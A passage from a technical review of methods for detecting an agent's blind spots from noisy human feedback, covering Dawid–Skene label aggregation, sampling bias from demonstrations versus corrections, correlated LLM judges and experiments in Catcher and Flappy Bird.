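With the perfect demonstrator, the starting probabilities for the three groups are 0, 0.3 and 0.5. The first M step gives a prior of 0.2, a blind-spot rate of 0.35 and a safe rate of 0.1625. For safe observations on the right, 30% of labels are "unacceptable", much closer to 0.35 than to 0.1625, so the E step gives these observations a probability above 0.999 of being blind spots. The method converges with 60 observations classed as blind spots, 50 of which are safe, and an accuracy of 50%.

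The method sorts three groups into only two classes. The largest gap is between no mismatches and some, so a cutoff there fits the labels better than the correct cutoff does.

With the imperfect demonstrator, both safe groups have the same share of mismatches, so only two groups remain. The first round moves the blind spots to 0.87 and the safe observations to 0.25, and two more rounds separate them almost completely.

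The demonstrator's variety mattered more than the agent's training. With an imperfectly trained agent, accuracy was 0.388 with the perfect demonstrator and 0.944 with the imperfect one. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when most observations are safe, because labelling everything safe would also score well. But with the well-trained agent, the classifier's F1 score on labelled observations also rose, from 0.134 to 0.628, so the improvement was real. The classifier's estimate of the prior was still too low, which affects how often the agent later asks for help.

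This does not mean that sloppy demonstrations are good in general. The imperfect demonstrator never did anything unacceptable and varied its actions wherever it had a choice. People's actions vary less evenly, because people have little choice at a red light and plenty on an empty road. That unevenness would bring back the two groups of safe observations.

### Three assumptions

The pooled method treats the labels for an observation as independent once its class is known, but labels collected along a trajectory often aren't. With the first-round rates of 0.5 and 0.125, every "unacceptable" label multiplies the odds of a blind spot by 4. Suppose a driver changes lane behind a small red car, which the agent would not have done, and this one decision is recorded as ten mismatches. Starting from a prior of 0.2, the method gives odds of about 260,000 to 1 in favour of a blind spot, whereas counting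 the lane change once would give even odds.

A formula from survey sampling measures how much such repetition is worth. If k labels have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

> k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent labels. Ten frames with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.1 labels. Counting one label per encounter is a simple remedy, though separate encounters on the same street at the same hour may still be correlated.

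The method also assumes one rate of "unacceptable" labels for all blind spots and one for all safe observations. The previous example showed what happens when the safe rate varies. Variation among blind spots is more dangerous because the common faults determine the estimated rate. Suppose the method estimates that blind spots receive "unacceptable" labels at a rate of 0.5. With a prior of 0.2, ten "acceptable" labels then lower the probability of a blind spot to about 0.0002. For a blind spot that is harmful in only 1% of encounters, the correct probability is 0.18. The method would be far too confident that the observation is safe, and the constraint on c does not prevent this.

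An alternative is to give every item its own difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares Dawid–Skene with GLAD, a model that has one number for each annotator's ability and one for each item's difficulty. GLAD has fewer parameters, but it assumes that annotators confuse the classes equally often in both directions. Direct labels for blind spots have very asymmetric errors, since the large white vehicle looks harmless 90% of the time and a safe observation never looks harmful. A suitable model would need a separate error rate for each observation, without assuming symmetry.

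The third assumption is that the classes are identifiable, meaning that only one set of rates fits the data. This assumption fails with two labels per observation. If 20% of observations are blind spots with a rate of 0.5 and the rest have a rate of 0.125, then 20% of labels are "unacceptable", and 6.25% of observations have two such labels. Both figures are the same if 50% of observations are blind spots with a rate of 0.35 and the rest have a rate of 0.05. Even with unlimited observations, nobody could tell from two labels each whether 20% or 50% of the observations are blind spots.

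A third label makes the two cases distinguishable in principle. The share of observations with three "unacceptable" labels is 2.7% in one case and 2.2% in the other, so telling them apart takes many observations. If each observation has only one label, the method returns its input unchanged. Every observation starts at 0 or 1, the M step estimates rates of 0 and 1, and the E step reproduces the starting values.

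The labels alone also can't determine which of the two groups is the blind spots, because swapping the groups' names fits the data equally well. The choice depends on the starting values, which are set on the assumption that blind spots have more "unacceptable" labels. That assumption is reliable for direct labels but not for comparisons, where harmless differences at a safe observation can outnumber the mismatches at a blind spot.

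### Anchors and doubtful verdicts

Having people determine the true class of a few items can help protect against a wrong cutoff. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses Dawid–Skene to combine labels from two language models that classify how programmers used AI. It takes the starting prior and confusion matrices from 400 human annotations instead of the models' labels, and adds imaginary counts that favour accurate annotators.

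This would work in the invented example with the perfect demonstrator. Suppose a judge who knows the real states examines 20 observations in proportion to the groups, so that 8 come from the safe left, 10 from the safe right and 2 from the blind spots. The starting values are a prior of 0.1, a blind-spot rate of 0.5 and a safe rate of 0.167. The E step then gives the safe observations on the right a probability of about 0.0004 of being blind spots. The method keeps the correct division because EM stops at the nearest good solution, even though the wrong division fits the labels better. The anchor would fail if the mismatch rate of the safe observations on the right were much closer to that of the blind spots.

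The method's output can also show where more labels are needed. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) ranks the verdicts of language-model judges by the entropy of the Dawid–Skene probability, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the verdict is certain and 1 when its probability is one half. A simpler score uses the entropy of the votes, which is 0 whenever the judges agree, even if they are all wrong.

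The distinction matters for blind spots because a run of "acceptable" labels is never conclusive. In the example with c = 0, the red car has five "acceptable" labels, so its vote entropy is 0. But its Dawid–Skene probability of 0.125 gives an entropy of 0.54, so it is still worth checking. However, the certainty of the Dawid–Skene probability is only as trustworthy as the assumption of independence.

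### When the judges share their errors

Developers increasingly use panels of language models as judges, which breaks the independence assumption in a new way. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), such judges share training data and methods, so their errors are correlated and their consensus looks like stronger evidence than it is.

Kohli (2026) measured this loss in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each pair was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so by the formula above, their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

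On this dataset, a majority vote of the panel was right 72.0% of the time, while a majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Dawid–Skene did worse than the panel's vote, at 70.7%, probably because it estimates judges' accuracy from how they agree with each other, so judges who make the same mistakes look accurate and get more weight. On another dataset, it did slightly better than the vote, closing about a tenth of the gap to independent judges. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy also barely helped.

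All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of the models are now old, and Kohli notes that newer ones may be less alike. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar, though, and models from different companies were almost as correlated as models from the same company.

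By the same measure, panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many. This estimate comes from drawing ten answers per item at random from the pooled human answers. Because that treats people as interchangeable, it can't detect two people who regularly make mistakes on the same items, so a real panel may be less independent. Still, adding a second kind of judge probably does more to reveal blind spots than adding a tenth judge of the same kind.

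### When there is no single true label

Dawid–Skene assumes that each item has one true class and treats disagreement between labellers as error. That assumption suits a simulated judge, but not people who disagree about what is acceptable. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) instead try to predict a whole population's answers from those of a few people.

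Thirty-nine people in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. The methods used answers from some members of a group of 20 to predict the distribution of answers among the 19 people outside it. The simple method averaged the answers and pulled the result towards a prior. The more sophisticated one was a model trained on earlier questions.

When the researchers reduced the answers to two options, the trained model had almost no advantage over averaging. With five-point answers, it needed about 44% fewer people to do as well as averaging, and with 11-point answers about 54% fewer. Kagrecha and colleagues explain that averaging discards information when there are more than two options. To estimate how many people would give a rating of at most 2, it counts only whether each person did so, not whether the others answered 3 or 5.

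This suggests that "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are poor labels when human judges have different standards. A driver who rates the agent's lane choice 2 out of 5 and its behaviour near an ambulance 1 out of 5 records a difference that two "unacceptable" labels would lose. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also suggest a continuous quality rating as a next step. However, the evidence comes from a study of opinions about social questions, in which nobody judged an agent's actions.

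### When each item has only one label

Much of the human feedback used to train language models has no repeated labels at all. One person compares two responses to a prompt and picks the better one, and developers then train a reward model, which gives each response a score. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) addresses this case by weighting the training data instead of estimating a true label for each item. The reward model r has the usual loss for one comparison:

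> −log σ(r(prompt, preferred response) − r(prompt, other response))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If the person's choice was recorded backwards, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores in the wrong direction. Giving unreliable data a low weight reduces that push. The paper reports that weighting works on real human preference data in a variety of settings.

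This improves on Dawid–Skene wherever single labels come from many sources of different quality, since Dawid–Skene can learn nothing from an item with one label. But it would need to be used carefully where the agent has blind spots. If one group of drivers works near a hospital and reports that the agent often ignores ambulances, their labels will conflict with everyone else's. A method that gives conflicting data less weight would suppress the only labels that reveal the fault.

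## The bias of labels collected along trajectories

Drivers seldom meet ambulances unless they work near a hospital, so the agent learns little about ambulances from other drivers' labels, however many there are and however accurate. Noise varies from label to label, so it averages out as labels accumulate. Bias pushes all the labels in the same direction, so collecting more of them makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

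Suppose a car's actions are unacceptable 1% of the time on quiet streets and 20% of the time near a hospital, and the car will spend half its time in each place. The true rate is 10.5%. If the person collecting the labels spends only 5% of the time near the hospital, the estimated rate will average 1.95%. The standard error of that estimate falls from about 1.4 percentage points with 100 labels to 0.14 points with 10,000, but the estimate remains 8.55 points too low on average.

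### Which states a policy reaches

Every policy spends its time in some states and not in others. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define the state distribution of a policy π over a task of T steps as

> d_π(s) = (1/T) × (sum over t = 1 to T of the probability that π is in state s at step t)

A policy's state distribution gives the share of its time that the policy spends in each state s. Demonstrations sample states from the distribution of the judge's policy. Corrections sample them from the distribution of the agent's policy, altered by the judge's interruptions. Random states come from a uniform distribution that no policy would produce.

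In a simple example, an agent moves along a row of six positions, with a hazard at position 6. The agent learned in a simulator without the hazard, so it always tries to step right. Every run starts at position 3 and lasts three steps. A lenient judge accepts the agent's intended step at positions 1 to 4, where there is still time to turn back, and rejects it at 5 and 6. When demonstrating, the judge walks left to position 1 and stays there.

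| Source of labels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, judged | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Corrections | none | none | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable | none |
| Reviewed demonstrations | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | none | none | none |
| Compared demonstrations | unacceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable | none | none | none |

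A thousand runs would give a thousand labels at each visited position and still none at the others. The reviewed demonstrations contain no false labels, yet a model trained on them would learn that the agent is safe everywhere. The labels from the compared demonstrations are wrong at all three positions, but a model trained on them might flag every position, including the two dangerous ones. Corrections show where the danger begins. A model trained on them may extend the warning from position 5 to position 6, but there is no label at position 6 to confirm it.

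Corrections lose their advantage when a strict judge rejects every step to the right. The judge interrupts the agent at position 3 and sends it to 2, then interrupts again and sends it to 1. The corrected agent visits the same positions as the demonstrator, and nobody collects a label near the hazard.

### How a judge's skill hides the fault

Each position in that example corresponds to only one real state. When an observation corresponds to several real states, the judge's policy also affects which of those states get labels, because the judge can see the feature that the agent can't observe.

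Suppose a driver meets 1,000 large white vehicles, of which 900 are vans and 100 are ambulances. The driver recognises 90 of the ambulances from a distance and pulls over early, but comes up close behind the other 10 and all the vans. In this driver's demonstrations, the state "large white vehicle close ahead" is harmful in 10 of 910 encounters, or 1.1%. The agent never pulls over early, so the same state would be harmful in 10% of its encounters. With direct labels, a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful case requires 29 encounters at the agent's rate and about 270 at the driver's. If the driver pulls over early for every ambulance, the demonstrations will never include a harmful case, however many are collected.

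The share f of harmful encounters therefore depends on whose policy π leads to the observation o. With a as the agent's action at o, it is

> f_π(o) = (sum of d_π(s) × A(s, a)) / (sum of d_π(s))

where both sums run over the real states s that share the observation. A more skilful demonstrator makes f smaller, so the agent gets less warning from watching a better driver.

### Trajectories compared with random states in Catcher

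The two games show the same pattern. In Catcher, the demonstrator moves away from bad fruit, so demonstrations mostly produce labels for states where the paddle is far from it. The agent moves towards all fruit, so corrections produce labels for states where the paddle is closer to the bad fruit. In Flappy Bird, the demonstrator flies low at the copper pipes, while the agent climbs a little before the judge intervenes.

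Corrections still do not cover the worst states. Ramakrishnan and colleagues noted that the judge steers the agent away before it reaches them, so an agent that starts a task near a blind spot has learned nothing about it and does not know to move away.

Their comparison of feedback types in Catcher gives separate F1 scores for "seen" observations, which the feedback covered, and "unseen" ones, to which the model had to generalise.

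| Feedback | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, compared | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Compared demonstrations | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

In this game, the choice of states to label affected the score far more than false labels did. Judged random states and reviewed demonstrations had the same kinds of noise and differed only in how the states were chosen. Replacing random states with demonstrations lowered the score on seen observations from 0.996 to 0.476 with a strict judge, and from 0.825 to 0.084 with a lenient one. Adding action-mismatch noise to random states barely lowered the score.

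Corrections and reviewed demonstrations differ only in whose policy produces the states. With a lenient judge, corrections score 0.636 on seen observations and reviewed demonstrations score 0.084. With a strict judge, their scores are almost equal. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that a strict judge redirects the agent whenever it departs from the best action, so the agent never gets far from the demonstrator's path, as the six positions illustrate.

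Reviewing the demonstrations made the lenient result worse, even though it removed false labels. The researchers explain that few "unacceptable" labels remained after the review, which made the estimate of how common blind spots are less accurate. Without the review, false "unacceptable" labels probably made up for some of the missing true ones. The result shows that removing noise from a biased sample can reduce accuracy, though that is a poor reason to keep false labels.

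A detector that flags every observation would have an F1 score higher than 0.084 unless blind spots made up less than about 4.4% of the test. If a share q of the observations are blind spots, this detector has a precision of q, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 2q / (1 + q), which is 0.18 when q = 0.1.

The low scores on seen observations are surprising, since the judge labelled them. Filtering by skill may be part of the reason. A demonstrator who reaches "paddle under the fruit" almost only when the fruit is good produces many correct "acceptable" labels for that observation, even though it is a blind spot.

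The comparison is imperfectly controlled in two ways. Each type of feedback covers different observations, so both the "seen" and "unseen" scores come from different test sets for each type. Labels along a trajectory also resemble each other more than random ones do, so part of the gap may come from repetition. Neither flaw is likely to explain a fall from 0.825 to 0.084. But the results come from one small game with a simulated judge, and the size of the gap depends on how strongly the demonstrator avoids the places where the agent fails.

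Coverage may help explain why imperfect demonstrators were more useful. They also raised the score on unseen observations from 0.258 to 0.396, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the better performance to more evenly spread mismatches. However, a lenient judge accepts some actions that move towards bad fruit, so these demonstrators probably visited more of the dangerous states. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

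### Why small errors compound

Imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions, has the same problem. The program trains on states the expert reached but has to act in states its own actions lead to. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the program's errors can compound, and that the bound on how much worse it does than the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

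Let ε be the probability that the program picks a different action from the expert in a state drawn from the expert's own distribution. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the total expected cost over T steps. Ross and colleagues restate the result as

> J(program) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for why the error grows with the square of T. The program makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1). If it never recovers, every step from t onward counts as an error, which makes T − t + 1 errors. Summing over t gives an expected total of roughly T²ε/2 when εT is small, because there are about T chances to make the first error and each one spoils about T/2 steps on average.

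The table shows the expected number of bad steps when ε is 0.001, for a program that recovers immediately after each error and for one that never recovers.

| Length of task | Recovers immediately | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 368 |

Accuracy measured on the expert's states would be 99.9% in every row. For a program that never recovers, lengthening the task from 10 to 100 steps multiplies the damage by nearly 90.

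Real tasks usually fall between the two columns. Ross and colleagues prove a milder bound for a program whose error rate is ε on the states it visits itself. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert acts from then on, the program's extra cost is at most uTε. For a car, u is small if a wrong action only causes a slight drift within the lane, which an expert could correct within a few steps, and large if it can send the car over a cliff. Demonstrations alone don't provide ε, because it must be measured on the program's own states.

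Asking the expert for help during training doesn't always stop the program's errors from compounding. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* constructs tasks in which a program that can question the expert does no better, in the worst case, than one that only copies demonstrations. Asking may still help on ordinary roads, where the program can often recover from a mistake.

These results concern programs that imitate, so they don't directly bound the errors of a blind-spot detector. If anything, the problem is worse for an agent trained in a simulator. An imitator follows the expert's path until its first mistake, but the Catcher agent has learned to head towards bad fruit and does so from the start. A detector can therefore be nearly perfect on the demonstrator's states and still fail soon after the agent takes over.

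*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) addresses a closer case, in which the learner may be unable to follow the expert's path. Earlier theory assumed that it could. An agent that doesn't represent ambulances is a learner of this kind, since no amount of training on a driver's demonstrations would let it pull over for ambulances but not for identical-looking vans. The paper defines a condition, "reward-agnostic policy completeness", under which a learner can still avoid quadratic growth in its errors.

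### Side effects learned from different feedback

A second series of experiments measured what agents did after learning from biased feedback. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) reported that different kinds of feedback bias what an agent learns about its side effects in different ways. The same researchers described the design in a short paper, *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020), and gave the fullest account in 2022.

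Their agents plan a route, use feedback to learn a penalty for each combination of state and action, and plan again. In the driving task, driving fast through a puddle carries a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. In the other main task, box-pushing, surfaces carry a penalty of 10, 5 or 0. The learner receives the exact penalty under random queries and exploration. Under other kinds of feedback, it records either 0 or the maximum of 10.

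| Feedback | Where it comes from | What the agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | Randomly chosen states and actions | The exact penalty |
| Strict approval | Randomly chosen states and actions | 10 for any side effect |
| Lenient approval | Randomly chosen states and actions | 10 for severe side effects only |
| Corrections | The agent's route, until a person interrupts | 10 for every action except the one the person specifies |
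| Compared demonstrations | The person's route | 10 for every mismatch |
| Exploration | The agent's route, with random actions 10%, 50% or 90% of the time | The exact penalty |

The corrections here are less precise than in Catcher. When a person interrupts, the agent treats every action except the suggested one as unacceptable in that state. If the person says "slow down" and turning left would also have been fine, the agent still records a penalty of 10 for turning left. This adds a kind of action-mismatch noise to feedback that would otherwise have none.

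Saisubramanian and colleagues averaged their results over 100 trials of planning and acting on five maps per task. When the agent could avoid all side effects, corrections needed the fewest labels to be effective. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the penalties with 500 samples. Lenient approval did worse because it gave no information about mild side effects.

Compared demonstrations reduced the penalties but did not always minimise them, even as the number of labels grew. The researchers point out that the agent receives too few examples of bad actions and no information about states that the demonstrations miss. Suppose the agent would drive fast through a puddle. A demonstrator who slows down at the puddle exposes the fault, but one who drives round it creates a mismatch at the turn-off, where nothing was wrong, and leaves the puddle unlabelled.

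But when every route in the box-pushing task had side effects, compared demonstrations did as well as the other methods. This is probably because even the demonstrator then had to cross a damaging surface, so the demonstrations included states that a careful person would otherwise have avoided.

Strict approval did worse in that setting, although it sampled states at random, because it records mild and severe side effects as equally bad. Random sampling doesn't correct this kind of distortion in how people express their judgement. If one route crosses three mildly damaging squares and another crosses two severely damaging ones, the true penalties are 15 and 20. Under strict approval they become 30 and 20, so the agent takes the more harmful route.

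Saisubramanian and colleagues also mapped how often each method sampled different parts of the driving task. Random sampling covered the most and exploration the least, but exploration was still enough for the agent to learn to avoid side effects. They explain that the explored region surrounds the agent's original route, where the states are often important for its task. Narrow coverage is therefore less harmful when it is centred on the agent's own path than on someone else's.

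The design also made narrow coverage easier to overcome than in Catcher. In the driving task, the penalty model used only three two-valued features: speed, whether there was a puddle and whether there was a pedestrian. These have eight combinations, while the grid has 225 positions. An agent that has splashed one pedestrian can therefore apply what it learned at all the other puddles. In Catcher, the agent's features are positions, so a label given far from the fruit is little help in predicting what happens close to it.

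The side-effect studies are useful support, but they are not fully independent of the work on blind spots. Ece Kamar is an author of both, the feedback types largely match, and the "human" feedback is simulated in both. The side-effect studies add evidence from different tasks, and they measure the harm that agents cause after learning, which is closer to what matters than an F1 score.

### A biased reward can still train a good agent

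In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) found that feedback that misses many states doesn't always produce poor behaviour. They simulated six types of feedback in ten tasks, including walking robots and motorway driving, trained a reward model on each type, and then used those models to train new agents.

For ratings and comparisons, the researchers took short stretches of behaviour, ranging from poor to good, from 20 saved stages in the training of expert agents. Demonstrations came only from the best experts, and the reward model learned to score these above random behaviour. A correction was an expert's better attempt from the same starting state, not an interruption in which a judge stops the agent.

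In the walking tasks, the models trained on demonstrations and corrections agreed least with the true reward. Metz and colleagues attribute this to the models' dependence on the expert's policy. A model that only has to tell expert behaviour from random behaviour need not learn how to rank the behaviour in between. If expert runs score 100 and random runs score 0, no training example teaches the model to rank a run that scores 60 above one that scores 40.

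Yet agents trained on such rewards sometimes did very well. In a task with a simulated humanoid, they came close to expert performance even though the reward agreed poorly with the true one. In a swimming task, demonstrations gave better results than any other feedback. In a task with a four-legged robot, by contrast, a reward that agreed closely with the true one produced agents well below expert level.

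This limits what the poor F1 scores in Catcher imply. A learned reward can be wrong about many states and still lead the agent to good behaviour, as long as it steers the agent correctly in the states it passes through. A blind-spot detector has a harder job because it has to recognise the bad states themselves.

Metz and colleagues also added increasing noise to the feedback. Models trained on ratings and comparisons then agreed much less with the true reward. Models trained on demonstrations already agreed poorly with it, and noise changed their agreement less. One would expect this if most of their error came from which behaviour they saw. In that case, cleaner demonstrations of the same expert behaviour would do little to reduce the error.

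### Judges who compare the agent with its past

The agent's policy can affect the labels themselves as well as which actions get labelled, because people often judge an action against how well the agent has been doing. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) found that the same decision may earn praise or criticism depending on the learner's current behaviour. A driving instructor might praise a beginner for stopping one metre past the line and criticise an experienced driver for doing the same.

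COACH, the learning algorithm they built on this finding, interprets feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action:

> advantage = value of this action − average value of what the agent usually does in this state

Suppose an action is worth 47 and the best possible action is worth 50. If the agent's usual behaviour is worth 40, the action's advantage is +7 and the judge approves. Once the agent's usual behaviour is worth 49, the same action has an advantage of −2 and the judge disapproves. A judge who always compared the action with the best possible one would see a loss of 3 both times and give the same label.

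The real state is the same for both labels, so better sensors would not resolve the contradiction. If a developer pools labels from both periods without recording which version of the agent each label concerns, the change in standard looks like state-representation noise. The strict and lenient judges in Catcher can't reproduce this effect, because they measure every action against the best one.

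Metz and colleagues' software has an option that would behave similarly. The software rates stretches of behaviour from 1 to 10 by dividing the range of returns into equal bands, and it can reset the bands as new behaviour arrives. If returns run from 0 to 100, a return of 55 gets a rating of 6. If the agent improves until returns run from 50 to 100 and the software resets the bands, the same return gets a 2.

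The interruptions in *Q-OIL* fit this pattern, since people took over when the robot stopped making progress, whether or not its latest action was unusually bad. Someone who expects steady improvement may reject an action they accepted a week earlier. This is a particular problem for corrections, which cover the agent's own states better than demonstrations do but depend more on what the judge expects of this agent.

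### Using one agent's labels for another

Developers often replace an agent with a new version and want to keep the old labels. But those labels may not identify the new version's blind spots, because B(o) depends on the action the agent chooses at o. For example, if the old version drove on past large white vehicles and the new one stops, an "unacceptable" label for driving on does not show whether stopping is acceptable.

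Even where the old and new agents choose the same action, a detector can become less accurate because the new agent spends its time in different states. Suppose a detector misses 5% of faults in states with many labels and 60% in states with few. If 95% of the old agent's faults occur in well-labelled states, the detector misses 7.75% of them overall. If only 60% of the new agent's faults occur in those states, it misses 27%. Its score on the old test data stays the same because the detector hasn't changed.

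The side-effect experiments test a mild form of this change. The agent collects labels along its original route and then plans a new one, which may pass through states with few labels. The learned penalty still worked in most cases, probably because speed and puddles matter in the same way everywhere on the map. The results with the four-legged robot are less encouraging, possibly because the new agents found behaviour unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the model's output no longer tracked the true reward.

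For language-model agents, a similar difference can arise even when the judge is a fixed rule. The rule-based checks that Lù and colleagues examined understated GPT-4o's success on WebArena much more than Qwen2.5-VL's. A developer who had measured the checks' accuracy only on Qwen's runs would have trusted them too much on GPT-4o's. A learned judge may also have picked up the habits of the agents in its training data, such as how they phrase answers or which tools they try first. The direct way to find out whether it still works on a new agent is to test it on that agent's runs, with fresh labels from people.

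## Turning the learned model into requests for help

Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid–Skene estimates to train a classifier that scores every observation, then choose a threshold score above which the agent asks the judge what to do.

### From estimated labels to a threshold

Because blind spots are rare, a classifier could achieve high accuracy by labelling everything safe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues counter this by oversampling: they repeat the blind spots in the training data until both classes are equally common. They train a random forest on this data, weighting each observation by the confidence of its estimated label. They choose the forest's settings by trying random combinations and keeping the one with the highest average F1 score in three-fold cross-validation, where the forest trains on two thirds of the data and predicts the remaining third, repeating until each third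 has been predicted once.

Oversampling inflates the forest's probabilities. If a share p of observations are blind spots and oversampling makes the two classes equal in the training data, the predicted odds are too high by a factor of (1 − p)/p, which is 19 when p is 0.05. An observation with a true probability of 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9. The forest would predict odds of 19 to 9, a probability of 0.68, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the observation.

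The researchers therefore hold back 30% of the data from the final training and use it to set the threshold. They choose the threshold so that the share of held-out observations flagged as blind spots equals the prior that Dawid–Skene estimated. With 30 held-out observations and a prior of 0.2, the threshold falls just below the sixth-highest score.

If the estimated prior is right, the model flags as many observations as there are blind spots. The number of missed blind spots then equals the number of false alarms, so precision equals recall and the rule weights both errors equally. If the estimated prior is half the true one, the model flags half as many observations as it should, however well it ranks them.

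Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this step calibration, but the word usually means making a model's probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 30% of the observations scored at 0.3 are blind spots. Moving the threshold does not change the inflated probabilities.

### Flappy Bird with the judge on call

In the final test, the agent acts in the "real" version of the game. When the model flags an observation, the agent asks the judge for the best action, takes it, and then returns to its own policy. The researchers compare this agent with one that never asks and one that asks at every step. Asking does not reduce the reward, so the table also gives the share of steps at which the agent asked.

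| Feedback behind the model | Strict judge: reward | Strict judge: steps with a request | Lenient judge: reward | Lenient judge: steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| None, never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| Compared demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |

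With a lenient judge, corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, and the agent asked for help at only 14% of steps. Compared demonstrations closed 39% with more requests. This is an improvement, but it doesn't make the agent safe. Flying high at a dangerous copper pipe carries a penalty of 100, and even the agent that always asks earns less than 13. If the rewards are averages per run, as seems likely, an agent that earns −125 still incurs that penalty more than once per run on average.

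### How cleaner labels did harm

Reviewed demonstrations with a lenient judge produced the worst result in the table, although their labels contain no false alarms. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trace the failure to the start of each run, where the demonstrator flies low. The agent would have flown higher, which a lenient judge accepts at this stage, so the review changed the mismatches to "acceptable". The agent therefore climbed without asking for help and reached heights at which it had no labels.

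The row of six positions with a hazard at the far end shows the same effect. After learning from reviewed demonstrations, the agent sets off towards the hazard without asking. After learning from compared demonstrations, it asks at position 3, and the judge sends it back. The false labels protect the agent because they make it ask before it leaves the demonstrated states, but they also cause many needless requests.

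In Catcher, too, compared demonstrations had a low F1 score, but the agent did well. They made it ask while it was still far from a bad fruit, and the judge told it to move away. Corrections needed fewer requests there but earned less reward, because an agent that started close to a bad fruit had no labels for its position. In Flappy Bird, corrections earned more reward than compared demonstrations and also needed fewer requests.

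Ramakrishnan and colleagues don't explain why an agent that asks at 5% of steps does worse than one that never asks. One possible reason is that the judge's answer is the best action for an agent that continues to act well, whereas this agent returns to its own policy at the next step. Occasional advice might, for example, save the bird from a crash, which carries a penalty of 10, but leave it flying high for longer, which carries a penalty of 100.

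Chance may also play a part. A strict judge counts every mismatch as an error, so reviewed and compared demonstrations should yield the same labels. Their rewards still differ by 47 points, which must come from the different constraints on Dawid–Skene or from variation between runs. The 57-point shortfall of reviewed demonstrations against never asking is not much larger than this difference. Their 187-point shortfall against compared demonstrations is much harder to attribute to chance.

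### Better detection, lower reward

In Catcher, imperfect demonstrators, who vary among the acceptable actions, greatly improved both the estimated labels and the classifier's ranking. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the ranking with the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of blind spots the classifier flags against the share of safe observations it flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen blind spot scores higher than a randomly chosen safe observation, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

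The area rose from 0.60 with perfect demonstrators to 0.96 with imperfect ones, but the agent's reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. Dawid–Skene's estimate of the prior was too low, which raised the threshold and reduced requests for help from 29% of steps to 15%. More labels made the reward worse, because the method's estimates became more certain while the prior stayed too low.

Suppose 20 of 100 observations are blind spots. A classifier that ranks the observations perfectly but uses an estimated prior of 0.05 flags five observations and misses 15 blind spots. A classifier that flags 60 observations at random misses eight on average. The second classifier doesn't distinguish blind spots from other observations, but it leaves the agent safer because the agent asks for help 12 times as often.

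When the researchers set the threshold from the true prior, imperfect demonstrators led to much higher reward than perfect ones. The ranking was therefore good, and the problem was the threshold. Nobody would know the true prior outside an experiment, so the researchers also tried a practical fix. The agent uses 33% of its label budget for perfect demonstrations, which serve only to estimate the prior. The other 67% goes to imperfect demonstrations, which the agent uses to estimate the labels and train the classifier.

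This repair earned much more than imperfect demonstrations alone. It works because perfect demonstrations err on the side of caution: they make many safe observations look like blind spots, which raises the prior. In the invented example with 10 blind spots among 100 observations, they led to an estimate of 60. A classifier with a perfect ranking would then flag all 10 blind spots, along with 50 safe observations. The repair depends on one error offsetting another, and on a judge who can demonstrate in two different ways on request.

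### Did relaxing the assumptions help?

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tested an agent with only limited training time in the simulator. The table gives all four combinations in Catcher, each with 50,000 labels.

| Demonstrator | Agent's training | Accuracy of estimated labels | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Reward | Steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 29% |
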